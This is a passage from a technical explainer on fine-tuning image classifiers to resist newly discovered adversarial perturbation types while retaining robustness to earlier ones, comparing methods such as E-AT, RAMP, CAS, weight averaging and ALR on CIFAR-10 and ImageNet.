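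Proportional sampling contributed little to this result. When Croce and Hein chose between l1 and l-infinity with equal probability, union accuracy was also 42.2%. Starting from l2-trained and l1-trained networks, proportional sampling added 0.5 and 0.7 points, about as much as results varied between runs. E-AT's advantage over random choice among three attacks therefore seems to come mainly from leaving out l2. A defender who has just learned of StAdv can't leave it out in the same way, because there is no mixture argument that training on two other attacks would cover it. Dai and colleagues kept the sampling rule and applied it to all known attacks.

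The method also worked on WideResNet-70-16, a very large CIFAR-10 network. Three epochs of fine-tuning raised its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2% but lowered its l-infinity accuracy from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, one epoch raised the union accuracy of XCiT-S, a small vision transformer, from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.0%. An epoch of E-AT on ImageNet took about 13.5 hours.

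Quick fine-tuning depends on a robust starting point. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned a ResNet-18 that had no adversarial training, clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 66.6% after three epochs, and union accuracy reached only 29.8%. After 15 epochs, union accuracy was 40.0%, still lower than a robust starting model reached in three.

The model that is most robust before an update isn't necessarily the most robust afterwards. Croce and Hein compared three ResNet-50 networks, trained on l-infinity, l2 and LPIPS attacks respectively. Before fine-tuning, the networks' union accuracies against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks combined were 5.0%, 23.0% and 27.7%. After three epochs of E-AT, they were 43.4%, 41.7% and 42.3%, so the l-infinity network went from last to slightly ahead. Their explanation is that l-infinity is the hardest of the three attacks on CIFAR-10, and this network had already trained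 on it. The other two networks would still have protected the defender better during the grace period.

### How long to train and which checkpoint to keep

Most of the gain in union accuracy comes in the first five epochs. In a separate run on the l-infinity-trained ResNet-18, union accuracy was 41.2% after three epochs of E-AT, 43.1% after five and 43.2% after fifteen. Clean accuracy kept improving, from 82.3% to 84.6%. A defender could release a five-epoch update to meet a deadline and later replace it with one trained for longer, which would make fewer mistakes on ordinary images.

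Published learning rates, which set how far each batch moves the weights, vary a hundredfold. Croce and Hein start their CIFAR-10 runs at 0.05 or 0.01, whichever works better for the network, and divide the rate by ten at each epoch. Dai and colleagues fine-tune for ten epochs starting at 0.001, a hundredth of their starting rate for initial training. Wang and colleagues use 0.1, also for ten epochs. The networks, attacks and schedules also differ, so a defender should try several rates on their own model.

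After each epoch, Dai and colleagues test the model on the attacks used in training and keep the best checkpoint. For the worst-attack rule, this is the checkpoint with the highest union accuracy. For rules that run one attack per batch, the test also draws one attack per batch, so its result is close to an average over attacks. This can favour a checkpoint with lower union accuracy. For example, if one checkpoint has 70% accuracy under l2 and 40% under StAdv, and another has 58% and 50%, their averages are 55% and 54%. The test would favour the first, although its union accuracy can't exceed 40%, while the second's could reach 50%.

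A defender with a limit on union error should choose the checkpoint with the highest union accuracy among those that stay within the limit on clean error. The final test should use different images from those used for selection, because the highest of ten noisy accuracy measurements tends to overestimate the checkpoint's true accuracy.

### RAMP

Jiang and Singh (2024) found in *RAMP* that fine-tuning on a new attack can quickly damage robustness to the old one. After one epoch of fine-tuning on l1 attacks, a network trained on l-infinity attacks had lost much of its l-infinity accuracy on the training images. Their method adds a penalty intended to preserve the network's correct predictions on attacked images.

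For each batch, the trainer runs an old attack $q$ and a new attack $r$. Let $C$ be the set of $n_c$ images that the network classifies correctly under the old attack, and let $p_q$ and $p_r$ be the class probabilities it gives under each. The loss is

$$L=L_{\max}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in C}\text{KL}\big(p_q(x_i)\,\|\,p_r(x_i)\big)$$

Here $L_{\max}$ is the worst-attack loss over the two attacks, and the KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If a two-class network gives an image's correct class a probability of 0.8 under the old attack and 0.3 under the new one, the penalty for that image is 0.53. An image that the network already got wrong under the old attack adds nothing to the penalty.

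ALR, the penalty from the previous section, compares an attacked image with the clean one, whereas RAMP compares two attacked versions of the same image. RAMP therefore needs two searches per batch, regardless of how many attacks are known. Jiang and Singh compute the volume of each attack's ball and choose the two attacks with the largest volumes. StAdv has no such volume in pixel space, so a defender would need another criterion, such as choosing the two attacks against which the model is least accurate.

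Jiang and Singh compared RAMP with their own runs of E-AT:

| Network | Clean, E-AT and RAMP | l-infinity, E-AT and RAMP | Union, E-AT and RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 89.6 → 90.6 | 54.4 → 54.7 | 51.6 → 53.3 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 85.3 → 84.3 | 46.5 → 47.0 | 41.6 → 43.3 |
| XCiT-S, ImageNet | 68.4 → 66.0 | 38.1 → 35.7 | 23.4 → 29.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 58.2 → 55.6 | 26.9 → 25.1 | 17.8 → 20.9 |

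RAMP's ImageNet gains may be overstated. Croce and Hein reported union accuracies of 26.7% and 21.7% after fine-tuning the same two networks with E-AT, well above the 23.4% and 17.8% in Jiang and Singh's runs. Compared with Croce and Hein's figures, RAMP gains 2.4 points on XCiT-S and loses 0.8 on ResNet-50. Differences in test images or training settings could explain why the two sets of E-AT results differ.

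The penalty itself also seems to add little to the worst-attack loss. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with two other combinations of attack limits. RAMP's union accuracies were 60.1% and 36.9%, against 60.0% and 36.6% for the ordinary worst-attack rule over all three attacks. RAMP's main benefit in these tests was needing two searches per batch instead of three. E-AT did worse, at 57.9% and 31.5%. It never trains on l2, which was the strongest attack in the second combination. A defender who leaves an attack out of training therefore has to check that training on the others still protects against it.

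### Choosing attacks with a bandit algorithm

Error is an imperfect guide to which attack to train on next. An attack may cause high error that more training can't reduce, or training on it may undo robustness to other attacks. Wang and colleagues try to measure how much training on each attack helps. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited number of plays between testing the machines and using the best one.

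Calibrated adversarial sampling (CAS) treats each attack as a slot machine whose reward has two parts. The first is how fast the loss under that attack has fallen over its most recent uses. The second is the attack's effect on other attacks, which CAS estimates from changes in their losses. Suppose the l2 loss rises from 0.8 to 1.0 between two l2 batches, and the trainer ran three StAdv batches and one ReColor batch in between. The logarithm of the loss has risen by 0.22, which gives a reward of −0.22. If all attacks are equally important, CAS assigns three quarters of this (−0.17) to StAdv and one quarter (−0.06) to ReColor. This split is crude, since the single ReColor batch might have caused the whole increase.

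With $R_v$ as the total payout of attack $v$ and $N_v$ as the number of times the trainer has used it, the attack's score is

$$S_v=\exp(\alpha R_v)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\sum_j N_j}{N_v}}$$

The trainer draws attacks with probability proportional to $S_v$ times an importance weight that the defender chooses. The square root makes the trainer more likely to draw attacks it has rarely used. After 100 batches, the square root is 1.5 for an attack used four times and 0.7 for one used 20 times. The constant $\alpha$, set to 10, controls how much the payouts matter.

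Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks on 21 attacks, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). These are the accuracies for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, averaged over five runs, with running times averaged over all three datasets:

| Rule | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 average robust | SVHN average robust | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.62 | 51.41 | 55.91 | 2,387 |
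| E-AT | 83.56 | 51.50 | 56.32 | 2,391 |
| Average | 84.56 | 51.46 | 56.33 | 47,241 |
| PCGrad | 84.44 | 52.07 | 57.58 | 47,824 |
| CAS | 85.26 | 51.79 | 57.76 | 2,408 |

PCGrad computes a gradient for every attack and removes the parts that conflict. It had the best average on CIFAR-10 but took 20 times as long as CAS, because it runs all 21 attacks on every batch.

CAS beat E-AT by 0.29 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than the standard deviation of either method (0.35 and 0.33). Its lead was clearer in clean accuracy and on SVHN. Random choice and the average rule scored almost the same on CIFAR-10, which supports the argument that they have the same goal. For a defender with many known attacks, these results strongly support running one attack per batch, but only weakly support choosing CAS over simpler sampling. The results are also weighted averages, so they don't show whether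 CAS improves union accuracy.

### Averaging the weights of several models

A defender can also train a separate copy of the model for each attack and average the copies' weights. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested this idea on l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks. With one old attack and one new attack, the procedure is as follows:

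1. Keep the deployed model, with weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$.
2. Fine-tune a copy on the new attack alone, giving $\theta_{\text{new}}$.
3. Form the mixture $w\,\theta_{\text{old}}+(1-w)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$ for several values of $w$.
4. Test each mixture and deploy the best.

The copies being averaged have to come from the same starting model, so that each weight plays a comparable role in all of them. Averaging two independently trained networks would generally combine unrelated weights.

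Mixing weights lets the defender change the balance between attacks without more training. If tests show that the update has lost too much l2 robustness, raising $w$ may restore some of it within minutes. With three models and proportions in steps of 0.2, there are only 21 mixtures to test. Croce and colleagues found that some mixtures beat the specialists. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of 90% l-infinity-trained weights and 10% l2-fine-tuned weights was more robust to l-infinity attacks than the l-infinity-trained model itself.

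Mixtures did less well against several attacks at once. On a WideResNet-28-10, the best mixture had a union accuracy of 42.0%, while a model trained with the worst-attack rule on all three attacks had 47.2%. Mixtures did about as well as joint training for pairs of similar attacks, such as l2 and l-infinity, but joint training was better for l1 and l-infinity. Croce and colleagues suggest that high robustness to both attacks is harder to preserve when they are more different. StAdv differs from l2 more than l1 differs from l-infinity, so the gap is probably larger there, though these experiments don't test it.

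### Penalties during the update

When the update includes ALR, the trainer draws an attack for each batch as usual and applies the ALR penalty for that same attack. Adding ALR lengthened Dai and colleagues' first CIFAR-10 update with proportional sampling from 2.4 to 3.5 hours.

To measure the penalty's effect on updates alone, Dai and colleagues repeated the ImageNette experiment from the previous section with initial models trained without any penalty. They fine-tuned each model on a new attack with and without a penalty, using proportional sampling, and compared union accuracy over the two attacks for all 144 attack pairs. When both attacks were of the same type, the new one had a larger limit.

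ALR raised union accuracy by at least one point in most pairs of attacks. The gain was 7.85 points when the first attack was l2 and the new one was Snow, and 8.66 points when the first was StAdv and the new one was Kaleidoscope. Dai and colleagues cite these as examples of large gains, so a typical update should gain less.

ALR often raised accuracy under the new attack. Its effect on accuracy under the first attack was mixed, and that accuracy generally fell when the new attack was l-infinity. Accuracy on clean images also tended to fall. Variation regularization, which compares two altered images, helped less consistently.

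Uniform noise lowered union accuracy in many pairs, and Gaussian noise was generally harmful too, although both had improved the first model. The results differ because the two models are evaluated on different sets of attacks. Noise penalties tend to reduce accuracy under the attacks used in training while improving it under others. A first model trained on l2 and tested on twelve attacks loses a little accuracy on one of them and may gain on the other eleven. After an update, both attacks in the union are training attacks, so union accuracy includes the full loss but excludes any gain against other attacks.

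Adding noise during an update might therefore still help against the next unforeseen attack. But the defender has to meet the strict limit on known attacks by the end of the grace period, and ALR is better for that.

### Common failures and their signs

A training attack that is too weak produces a model that only seems robust. Accuracy under the new attack rises quickly during training, then drops when the defender tests with more steps, several random starts or a different search procedure. Earlier work on the rule that takes the most damaging step at each point of the search reported a union accuracy of 47.0% for one CIFAR-10 model, but Croce and Hein found 41.4% when they tested the same model with a stronger search.

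Proportional sampling makes this failure worse. Suppose the model's true error under the new attack is 60%, but a weak search finds only 20%, while two old attacks have errors of 40% each. The new attack then gets 20% of the batches when it should get 43%. Running a stronger search on a few hundred images before training would reveal the problem with little compute.

Too high a learning rate can carry the weights away from the region where the old robustness holds. Wang and colleagues derive an approximate limit on how far the weights can safely move when the defender trains on the new attack alone:

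$$\|\Delta\theta\|<\frac{2\,\|\nabla R\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

Here $R$ is the average loss over the old and new attacks, $\psi$ is the angle between its gradient and the gradient of the new attack's loss, and $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how sharply $R$ curves. Moving the weights a distance $s$ changes $R$ by at most about $-\|\nabla R\|\,s\cos\psi+\frac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}s^2$. This bound is negative only when $s$ is below the limit. If $\|\nabla R\|$ is 0.5, $\cos\psi$ is 0.2 and $\lambda_{\max}$ is 10, the limit is 0.02. When the angle between the two gradients is 90 degrees or more, the formula doesn't guarantee that any distance is safe.

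The formula holds only near the starting weights and is impractical to compute for a large network, but it explains the signs of too high a learning rate. Clean accuracy and accuracy under old attacks both fall sharply during the first epoch, then swing widely from one epoch to the next. A small initial dip is normal, and clean loss also rose briefly at the start of Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning. If accuracy hasn't recovered by the time the learning rate drops, the defender should restart from the deployed weights with a lower rate.

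A new attack can also be strong enough to change an image's true label. In an extreme case, an l-infinity limit of half the brightness range lets the attacker move every pixel value to the middle of the range, which turns any photograph into the same grey square. No classifier can do better than chance on that square, and training on it teaches the network to attach ten different labels to one image.

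In milder cases, accuracy under the new attack stays low however long training continues, while clean accuracy and accuracy under the old attacks fall. Proportional sampling again makes this worse, because an attack whose error never drops keeps getting the largest share of the batches. A real but difficult attack can produce the same pattern, so the defender has to look at the images. If people can no longer give the altered images their original labels, the defender should lower the limit until they can. If people still label the images correctly, the attack exposes a weakness in the model, which needs more training or more capacity.

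## Checking how much earlier robustness the update kept

A fine-tuned model can resist the new attack and still be less robust to earlier attacks than the model it replaces. To check, the defender has to rerun every known attack against the updated weights. Stored adversarial examples are not enough, because the defender made them against the old weights.

### How to test an update

1. Set aside test images that played no part in training or in the choice of checkpoint.
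2. Run every known attack on every image against the new weights, with a stronger search than in training.
3. Record for each image whether the model labels it correctly when clean and under each attack.
4. From this record, compute union accuracy over the known attacks.
5. Compare this record with the previous model's record on the same images.
6. Repeat the test with several attack types that neither model has trained on.

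Calculating union accuracy requires the results for each image, because the separate accuracies for each attack only give a range. If accuracy is 60% under l2 and 60% under StAdv, union accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

The comparison with the previous model also has to be made image by image. In experiments on image classifiers, *Robustness Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* found that an update can improve both accuracy and robustness overall and still cause negative flips, which are new errors on inputs the old model got right.

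A stronger search in step 2 does not help if the model's gradients are useless. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a network on MNIST handwritten digits against l-infinity changes of up to 0.3. It had 78.1% accuracy when PGD searched for l2 changes, but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the labels the network returns. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are zero, so small changes to them barely affected the loss and gave PGD no useful gradient. Networks trained on l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together had the same fault.

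A defender should therefore include at least one attack that needs no gradients. This matters most when there is little old data to replay. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2025), which studies networks that learn new classes, reports that this shortage can also make gradients misleading.

Union accuracy does not cover attackers who combine attacks on one image. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on l-infinity attacks and on small rotations and shifts, and its union accuracy was 65.7%. When they let the attacker divide the limit between the two, for instance by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted pixel change, accuracy fell to 56.0%. A defender who expects combined attacks should add them to the test as separate attack types.

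### Sampling noise and variation between runs

An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ test images has a 95% margin of error of about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 50% accuracy, the margin is about ±1 percentage point on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and ±1.6 points on ImageNette's 3,925.

Comparing two models on the same images gives a smaller margin of error than comparing them on two independent samples. Suppose an update causes errors on 600 of 10,000 images that the old model got right and corrects 500 that it got wrong, so accuracy falls by one point. The margin depends only on the 1,100 images whose results changed, and is about $1.96\sqrt{1{,}100}/10{,}000$, or 0.65 points, so the loss is probably real. With two independent samples at 50% accuracy, the margin would be 1.4 points, and the defender could have dismissed the same loss as noise.

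Neither margin includes the variation between training runs. Dai and colleagues report one result per setting in their 2025 experiments, with no spread across repeated runs. However, their CIFAR-100 results include two sets of figures, apparently from separate runs, for a network trained from scratch on the same four attacks, with one attack chosen at random for each batch. Its StAdv accuracy is 24.79% in one set and 21.29% in the other, and its union accuracy is 14.57% and 13.60%. Differences of about one percentage point between methods in these experiments are therefore weak evidence, even where the test set is large.

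### The retained share

The retained share is the robust accuracy on an earlier attack after an update, divided by the robust accuracy on that attack before the update. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned an l2-trained CIFAR-10 network on StAdv alone, and its l2 accuracy fell from 69.7% to 45.45%, a retained share of 65%. With ALR in both initial training and the update, l2 accuracy fell from 69.84% to 62.22%, a retained share of 89%.

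Research on continual learning more often reports the drop in percentage points, here 24.25 and 7.62. The share of robustness kept is easier to compare between attacks of different difficulty, because a ten-point drop leaves 86% of the robustness when accuracy started at 70% but only half when it started at 20%.

The share can also mislead. A model that was barely robust before the update can keep all of its robustness and still be useless, and a share near 100% can hide many negative flips that were offset by corrections on other inputs. A defender with a limit on union error also needs the accuracies.

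### Four attacks in sequence on CIFAR-10

In their main experiment, Dai and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 against l2 attacks for 100 epochs, then updated it three times to introduce StAdv, l-infinity and ReColor in turn. Each update lasted ten epochs and started from the weights from the previous stage. They tested l2 and l-infinity accuracy with the full AutoAttack but used 20 search steps for StAdv and ReColor, so the accuracy figures for those two attacks are more likely to be too high.

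The table shows percent accuracy after the first, second and third updates. The last column covers only the attacks known at each stage. In the rows with ALR, the first model was also trained with ALR.

| Update method | l2 | StAdv | Union of known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 45.45 → 70.53 → 66.47 | 54.50 → 11.17 → 3.93 | 41.05 → 7.95 → 2.49 |
| New attack only, ALR | 62.22 → 69.15 → 61.58 | 61.50 → 47.33 → 25.77 | 55.04 → 36.66 → 19.20 |
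| Proportional sampling | 57.88 → 67.30 → 68.76 | 54.27 → 48.07 → 44.81 | 48.13 → 28.96 → 29.44 |
| Proportional sampling, ALR | 59.18 → 67.99 → 68.14 | 65.14 → 61.55 → 58.50 | 55.83 → 35.68 → 34.92 |
| Worst attack per image | 57.07 → 65.63 → 66.21 | 58.67 → 56.68 → 57.53 | 51.32 → 35.18 → 36.02 |

Without replay or ALR, the network lost most of its robustness to StAdv. Its StAdv accuracy fell from 54.5% to 11.17% after it trained on l-infinity attacks, and to 3.93% after it trained on ReColor. The final accuracy was 7% of what the first update had achieved, and close to the 2.08% the network had before training on StAdv. With proportional sampling and ALR, StAdv accuracy fell from 65.14% to 61.55% and then 58.5%, so the network retained 90%.

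Most of this protection came from replay. Over the same two updates, proportional sampling without ALR retained 83% of StAdv accuracy, while ALR without replay retained 42%. The worst-attack rule, which also replays old attacks, retained 98% without a penalty term. After a single update, though, ALR without replay had the highest l2 accuracy of the five methods, so a defender who tested only then would have concluded that replay was unnecessary.

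Lost robustness can also return. Without replay, l2 accuracy fell to 45.45% after the StAdv update but rose to 70.53% after the l-infinity update, though neither update used l2 examples. Training on l-infinity attacks gives considerable l2 robustness by itself, but a network that Dai and colleagues trained from scratch on only l-infinity attacks reached only 59.48% l2 accuracy. The fine-tuned network had therefore probably kept something from its original l2 training that l-infinity training could revive. A defender could not rely on this recovery, because it depended on which attack came next, and the model would have been much weaker against l2 attacks until then.

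At the end of the sequence, the worst-attack rule had the highest union accuracy, at 36.02%. Proportional sampling had 34.92% with ALR and 29.44% without it. With one run each, the 1.1-point gap between the top two is too small to rank them. Proportional sampling with ALR had better clean accuracy than the worst-attack rule, 87.62% against 83.64%, and a much shorter last update. The 5.48-point gain from adding ALR to proportional sampling is more convincing, and nearly all of it seems to come from StAdv, because l-infinity accuracy was almost the same either way (36.39% and 36.02%).

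### Attacks that the network had not yet met

Updating on StAdv made the network much less robust to l-infinity attacks, which the defender did not yet know about. Without ALR, l-infinity accuracy fell from 28.41% to 6.09% after training on StAdv alone, and to 14.38% with proportional sampling. With ALR and proportional sampling, it fell from 34.00% to 15.36%. ReColor accuracy fell far less, from 65.46% to 63.31% in the ALR network.

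This loss matters as soon as the next attack appears. The first model with ALR had a union accuracy of 31.27% over all four attacks, which would have met the 25% minimum that the invented timeline set for a grace period. After the StAdv update with ALR and proportional sampling, union accuracy was 15.29%. If l-infinity attacks then became known, the updated model would fall short of the 25% minimum on the day of discovery.

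A test limited to known attacks would have missed this loss, since the same update raised union accuracy over l2 and StAdv to 55.83%, the best of the five methods. To measure such losses, the defender has to keep some attack types out of training permanently. An update that does badly on these held-out attacks may still be the right one to deploy, because StAdv is a present threat and the next attack is only possible. But the defender then knows that another update may be needed soon.

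### Other image collections and another order

Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNette and CIFAR-100. They also ran it on all three datasets with the attacks in a different order (l-infinity, StAdv, ReColor, then l2). The table gives the final union accuracy over the four attacks, in percent. The last column shows networks trained from scratch on all four attacks with the worst-attack rule.

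| Images and first attack | New attack only | Proportional | Proportional, ALR | Worst attack | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 2.49 | 29.44 | 34.92 | 36.02 | 37.44 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 15.78 | 37.23 | 38.24 | 41.48 | 37.44 |
| ImageNette, l2 | 22.55 | 36.31 | 42.62 | 41.40 | 55.31 |
| ImageNette, l-infinity | 50.29 | 50.55 | 51.95 | 54.19 | 55.31 |
| CIFAR-100, l2 | 1.42 | 10.57 | 8.11 | 14.55 | 18.74 |
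| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 9.92 | 15.83 | 15.96 | 18.61 | 19.15 |

Every update method ended with a higher union accuracy in the order that began with l-infinity. One likely reason is that l-infinity is the hardest of the four attacks for most of these networks, and in this order it gets 100 epochs of initial training instead of ten epochs of fine-tuning. The two orders also end with different attacks, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to the first attack. Order also affected forgetting in *Defense without Forgetting* (2024). After plain fine-tuning on a sequence of five attacks, accuracy under PGD was 24.62% when PGD came first and 40.04% when it came last.

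Robustness also recovered in the l-infinity-first order on CIFAR-10. Without replay, l-infinity accuracy fell from 51.44% to 31.14% after the StAdv update and to 25.27% after ReColor, then rose to 44.93% when the network trained on l2. Training on either l2 or l-infinity attacks thus restored much of the robustness to the other. No other attack in the sequence did this for StAdv, and accuracy on it ended at 18.06%.

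Forgetting was much milder on ImageNette. When the l2-trained network trained on StAdv alone, its l2 accuracy fell from 83.95% to 77.86%, keeping 93% of its original value. StAdv accuracy rose from 68.31% to 73.10% after the l-infinity update, even without replay. Forgetting may have been milder partly because the l2 limit of 1 is small for photographs of this size. The original network's l2 accuracy was only about six points below its clean accuracy, so there was less robustness to lose. In the l-infinity-first order, training only on each new attack did almost as well as proportional sampling (50.29% versus 50.55%).

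On CIFAR-100, ALR had helped the first model little, and it did not help the updates either. When l2 was the first attack, proportional sampling had a final union accuracy of 8.11% with ALR and 10.57% without it. The penalty also reduced how much StAdv accuracy the model kept between the first and third updates. It kept 41% with ALR, falling from 26.59% to 10.89%, and 83% without it. Dai and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of resisting several attacks on CIFAR-100, where even clean accuracy is only 60% to 70%.

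### Longer updates

Longer fine-tuning usually helped when the defender replayed old attacks. On CIFAR-10, starting from l2, using 25 epochs per update instead of ten raised the worst-attack rule's final union accuracy from 36.02% to 36.87%. Accuracy for proportional sampling with ALR rose from 34.92% to 36.83%, which nearly closed the gap between the two methods. With plain proportional sampling, also starting from l2, accuracy rose from 36.31% to 40.69% on ImageNette but fell from 10.57% to 8.40% on CIFAR-100.

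When the network trained only on each new attack, without ALR, the longer updates lowered final union accuracy in four of the six experiments in the table above, perhaps because the network had more time to forget. On CIFAR-10, starting from l2, union accuracy fell from 2.49% to 1.92%. But the largest gain of all also came without replay, on ImageNette starting from l2, where union accuracy rose from 22.55% to 34.45%, mainly because the network became more robust to l-infinity attacks.

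Applying ALR to the network's features instead of its scores gave a final union accuracy of 37.15% on CIFAR-10 with ten-epoch updates, slightly higher than with the worst-attack rule. Clean accuracy was 83.94%, nearly four points lower than with ALR on the scores. Whether to apply ALR to features or scores depends on which of the defender's limits is harder to meet, the one on clean error or the one on union error.

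### Why training on a new attack damages old robustness

After training against one attack, the weights are near a minimum of the loss under that attack. The slope there is close to zero, so the effect of a small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, depends mainly on how sharply the loss curves:

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta+\Delta\theta)-L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\ \approx\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta$$

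Here $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. Two updates of equal length can raise the old loss by very different amounts, depending on their direction. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Moving the weights by 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.5 in the first direction and by 0.0005 in the second.

In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 10% of a new task's update, measured by squared length, lay in the sharpest 0.06% of directions, although an update for an unrelated task would be expected to miss them. The update raised the old task's loss about a thousand times more than a random change of the same length would have. This overlap occurred even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences.

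They attribute this to the weight matrices, which, after training on the old task, pass most of the signal through a few dimensions. These matrices shape both the sharp directions of the old loss and the gradients for the new task, which pushes both into the same small subspace. Peng and colleagues proved a version of this for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps. The effect disappears when the network has only one layer.

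These experiments tested new tasks, not new attack types, and used no replay. An update for a new attack keeps the same images and labels, so the old and new gradients may be more closely related than in these experiments. The formula still helps explain why replay works. Each batch of old attacks adds a gradient that opposes weight changes as soon as they start to raise the old loss steeply, but leaves the weights free to move in directions where that loss is flat.

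### Attacks that conflict

Replay can restore robustness to an earlier attack only if some set of weights is robust to both that attack and the new one. Tramèr and Boneh showed that for some data no such weights exist. They call two attack types mutually exclusive perturbations if no classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two attacks, can beat guessing, which is 50% for two equally common classes.

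The example has two labels, $+1$ and $-1$. One strong feature equals the label with probability $p_0$ and its opposite otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ is small. When $p_0$ is 95%, the strong feature is right 95% of the time. When $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.02, a single weak feature has the right sign only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all the weak features has a mean of 200 times the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time.

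The l-infinity attacker may change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.04. This barely touches the strong feature but is enough to reverse the average of all the weak ones. The l1 attacker may make changes that add up to 2. That is enough to turn the strong feature from $+1$ to $-1$, but it moves the sum of the weak features by only 2. The results for two simple classifiers are:

| Classifier | Clean | l-infinity | l1 | Average of the two attacks |
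|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |

A cleverer classifier that used both kinds of feature could not do better than 50%. The proof compares attacked examples that have opposite labels but look the same:

1. Take an example labelled $+1$. The l-infinity attacker shifts its weak features so that they look like those of label $-1$. The strong feature still looks like $+1$.
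2. Take an example labelled $-1$. The l1 attacker reverses its strong feature, which now looks like $+1$. The weak features still look like $-1$.
3. The two attacked examples come from the same distribution, so any classifier answers $+1$ equally often on both. Call this probability $a$. The answer is right for the first example and wrong for the second.
4. Reverse both labels. The attacked examples now have a strong feature that looks like $-1$ and weak features that look like $+1$. Call the probability of answering $+1$ on these $b$.
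5. Accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+a-b)$ under the l-infinity attack and $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+b-a)$ under the l1 attack. The two always add up to 1.

Replay cannot help here because the training data would contain indistinguishable examples with opposite labels. Any gain in accuracy under one attack comes with an equal loss under the other. The lower of the two accuracies is at most 50%, and union accuracy can't exceed it. A classifier can reach 50% union accuracy by always giving the same answer.

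Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for l-infinity attacks combined with rotations and shifts, which is closer to the conflict between pixel changes and StAdv. They arranged the features in a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions, where it is hard to tell from the weak ones. A classifier that ignores those positions is safe from the movement but must rely on weak features, which the l-infinity attacker can reverse. Average error is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, $N$ is 49, but the theorem gives no numerical limit for that case because it does not specify the size of the term.

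The conflict is much weaker on real photographs, which contain far more varied features than this example. Tramèr and Boneh trained separate CIFAR-10 networks on l-infinity attacks (limit 4/255) and l1 attacks, which reached accuracies of 71.0% and 66.2% under their own attack. Without any conflict between the attacks, one network could reach a union accuracy of up to 66.2%. The network they trained on both with the worst-attack rule reached 61.1%. The corresponding network for l-infinity attacks combined with rotations and shifts reached 65.7% out of a possible 71.0%.

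Even those gaps of about five points may not reflect true conflicts. The jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so they could resist both attacks on images they had seen, but they had not learned features that worked equally well on new images. More training data might therefore close part of the gap, whereas no amount of data would in the two-label example.

### Separating forgetting from conflict

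Whatever robustness a jointly trained network also lacks counts as conflict, and the rest of a loss as forgetting, but the split depends heavily on how that comparison network trained. In the l-infinity-first order on CIFAR-10, training on StAdv alone cost the network 20.3 points of l-infinity accuracy. Three networks that Dai and colleagues trained from scratch on both attacks divide this loss very differently:

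| Training rule for the comparison network | Its l-infinity accuracy | Points lost to conflict | Points lost to forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst attack per image | 44.96% | 6.5 | 13.8 |
| Random attack per batch | 40.86% | 10.6 | 9.7 |
| Average over attacks | 30.05% | 21.4 | −1.1 |

Dai and colleagues argue that the forgetting is independent of any trade-off because networks trained from scratch or with replay all reach at least 40% l-infinity accuracy at this stage. Their own average-rule network is an exception. It is a poor estimate of what is possible, since other networks resist both attacks much better. Using it as the baseline would wrongly suggest that the update caused no forgetting.

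The most robust comparison network gives the most reliable estimate. After a StAdv update with proportional sampling and ALR, one network had 46.39% accuracy under l-infinity and 64.13% under StAdv. Conflict between these two attacks can therefore explain at most about five of the 20.3 points. A more robust network might lower this limit further, so such experiments can show that a conflict is small but can't prove that one exists.

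The same reasoning applies to all four attacks. This table compares CIFAR-10 networks trained on one attack with networks trained on all four using the worst-attack rule, all without ALR:

| Attack in the test | Trained on that attack only | Three updates, l2 first | Three updates, l-infinity first | All four from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 69.70 | 66.21 | 60.70 | 57.62 |
| StAdv | 56.22 | 57.53 | 58.13 | 52.30 |
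| l-infinity | 51.44 | 37.77 | 44.21 | 41.69 |
| ReColor | 67.48 | 69.32 | 69.08 | 65.10 |

Both updated networks were at least as robust to StAdv as a network trained only on StAdv. Almost all of the drop in StAdv accuracy to 3.93% without replay was therefore due to forgetting, which a defender could have avoided. Training on the other attacks did not reduce ReColor robustness either.

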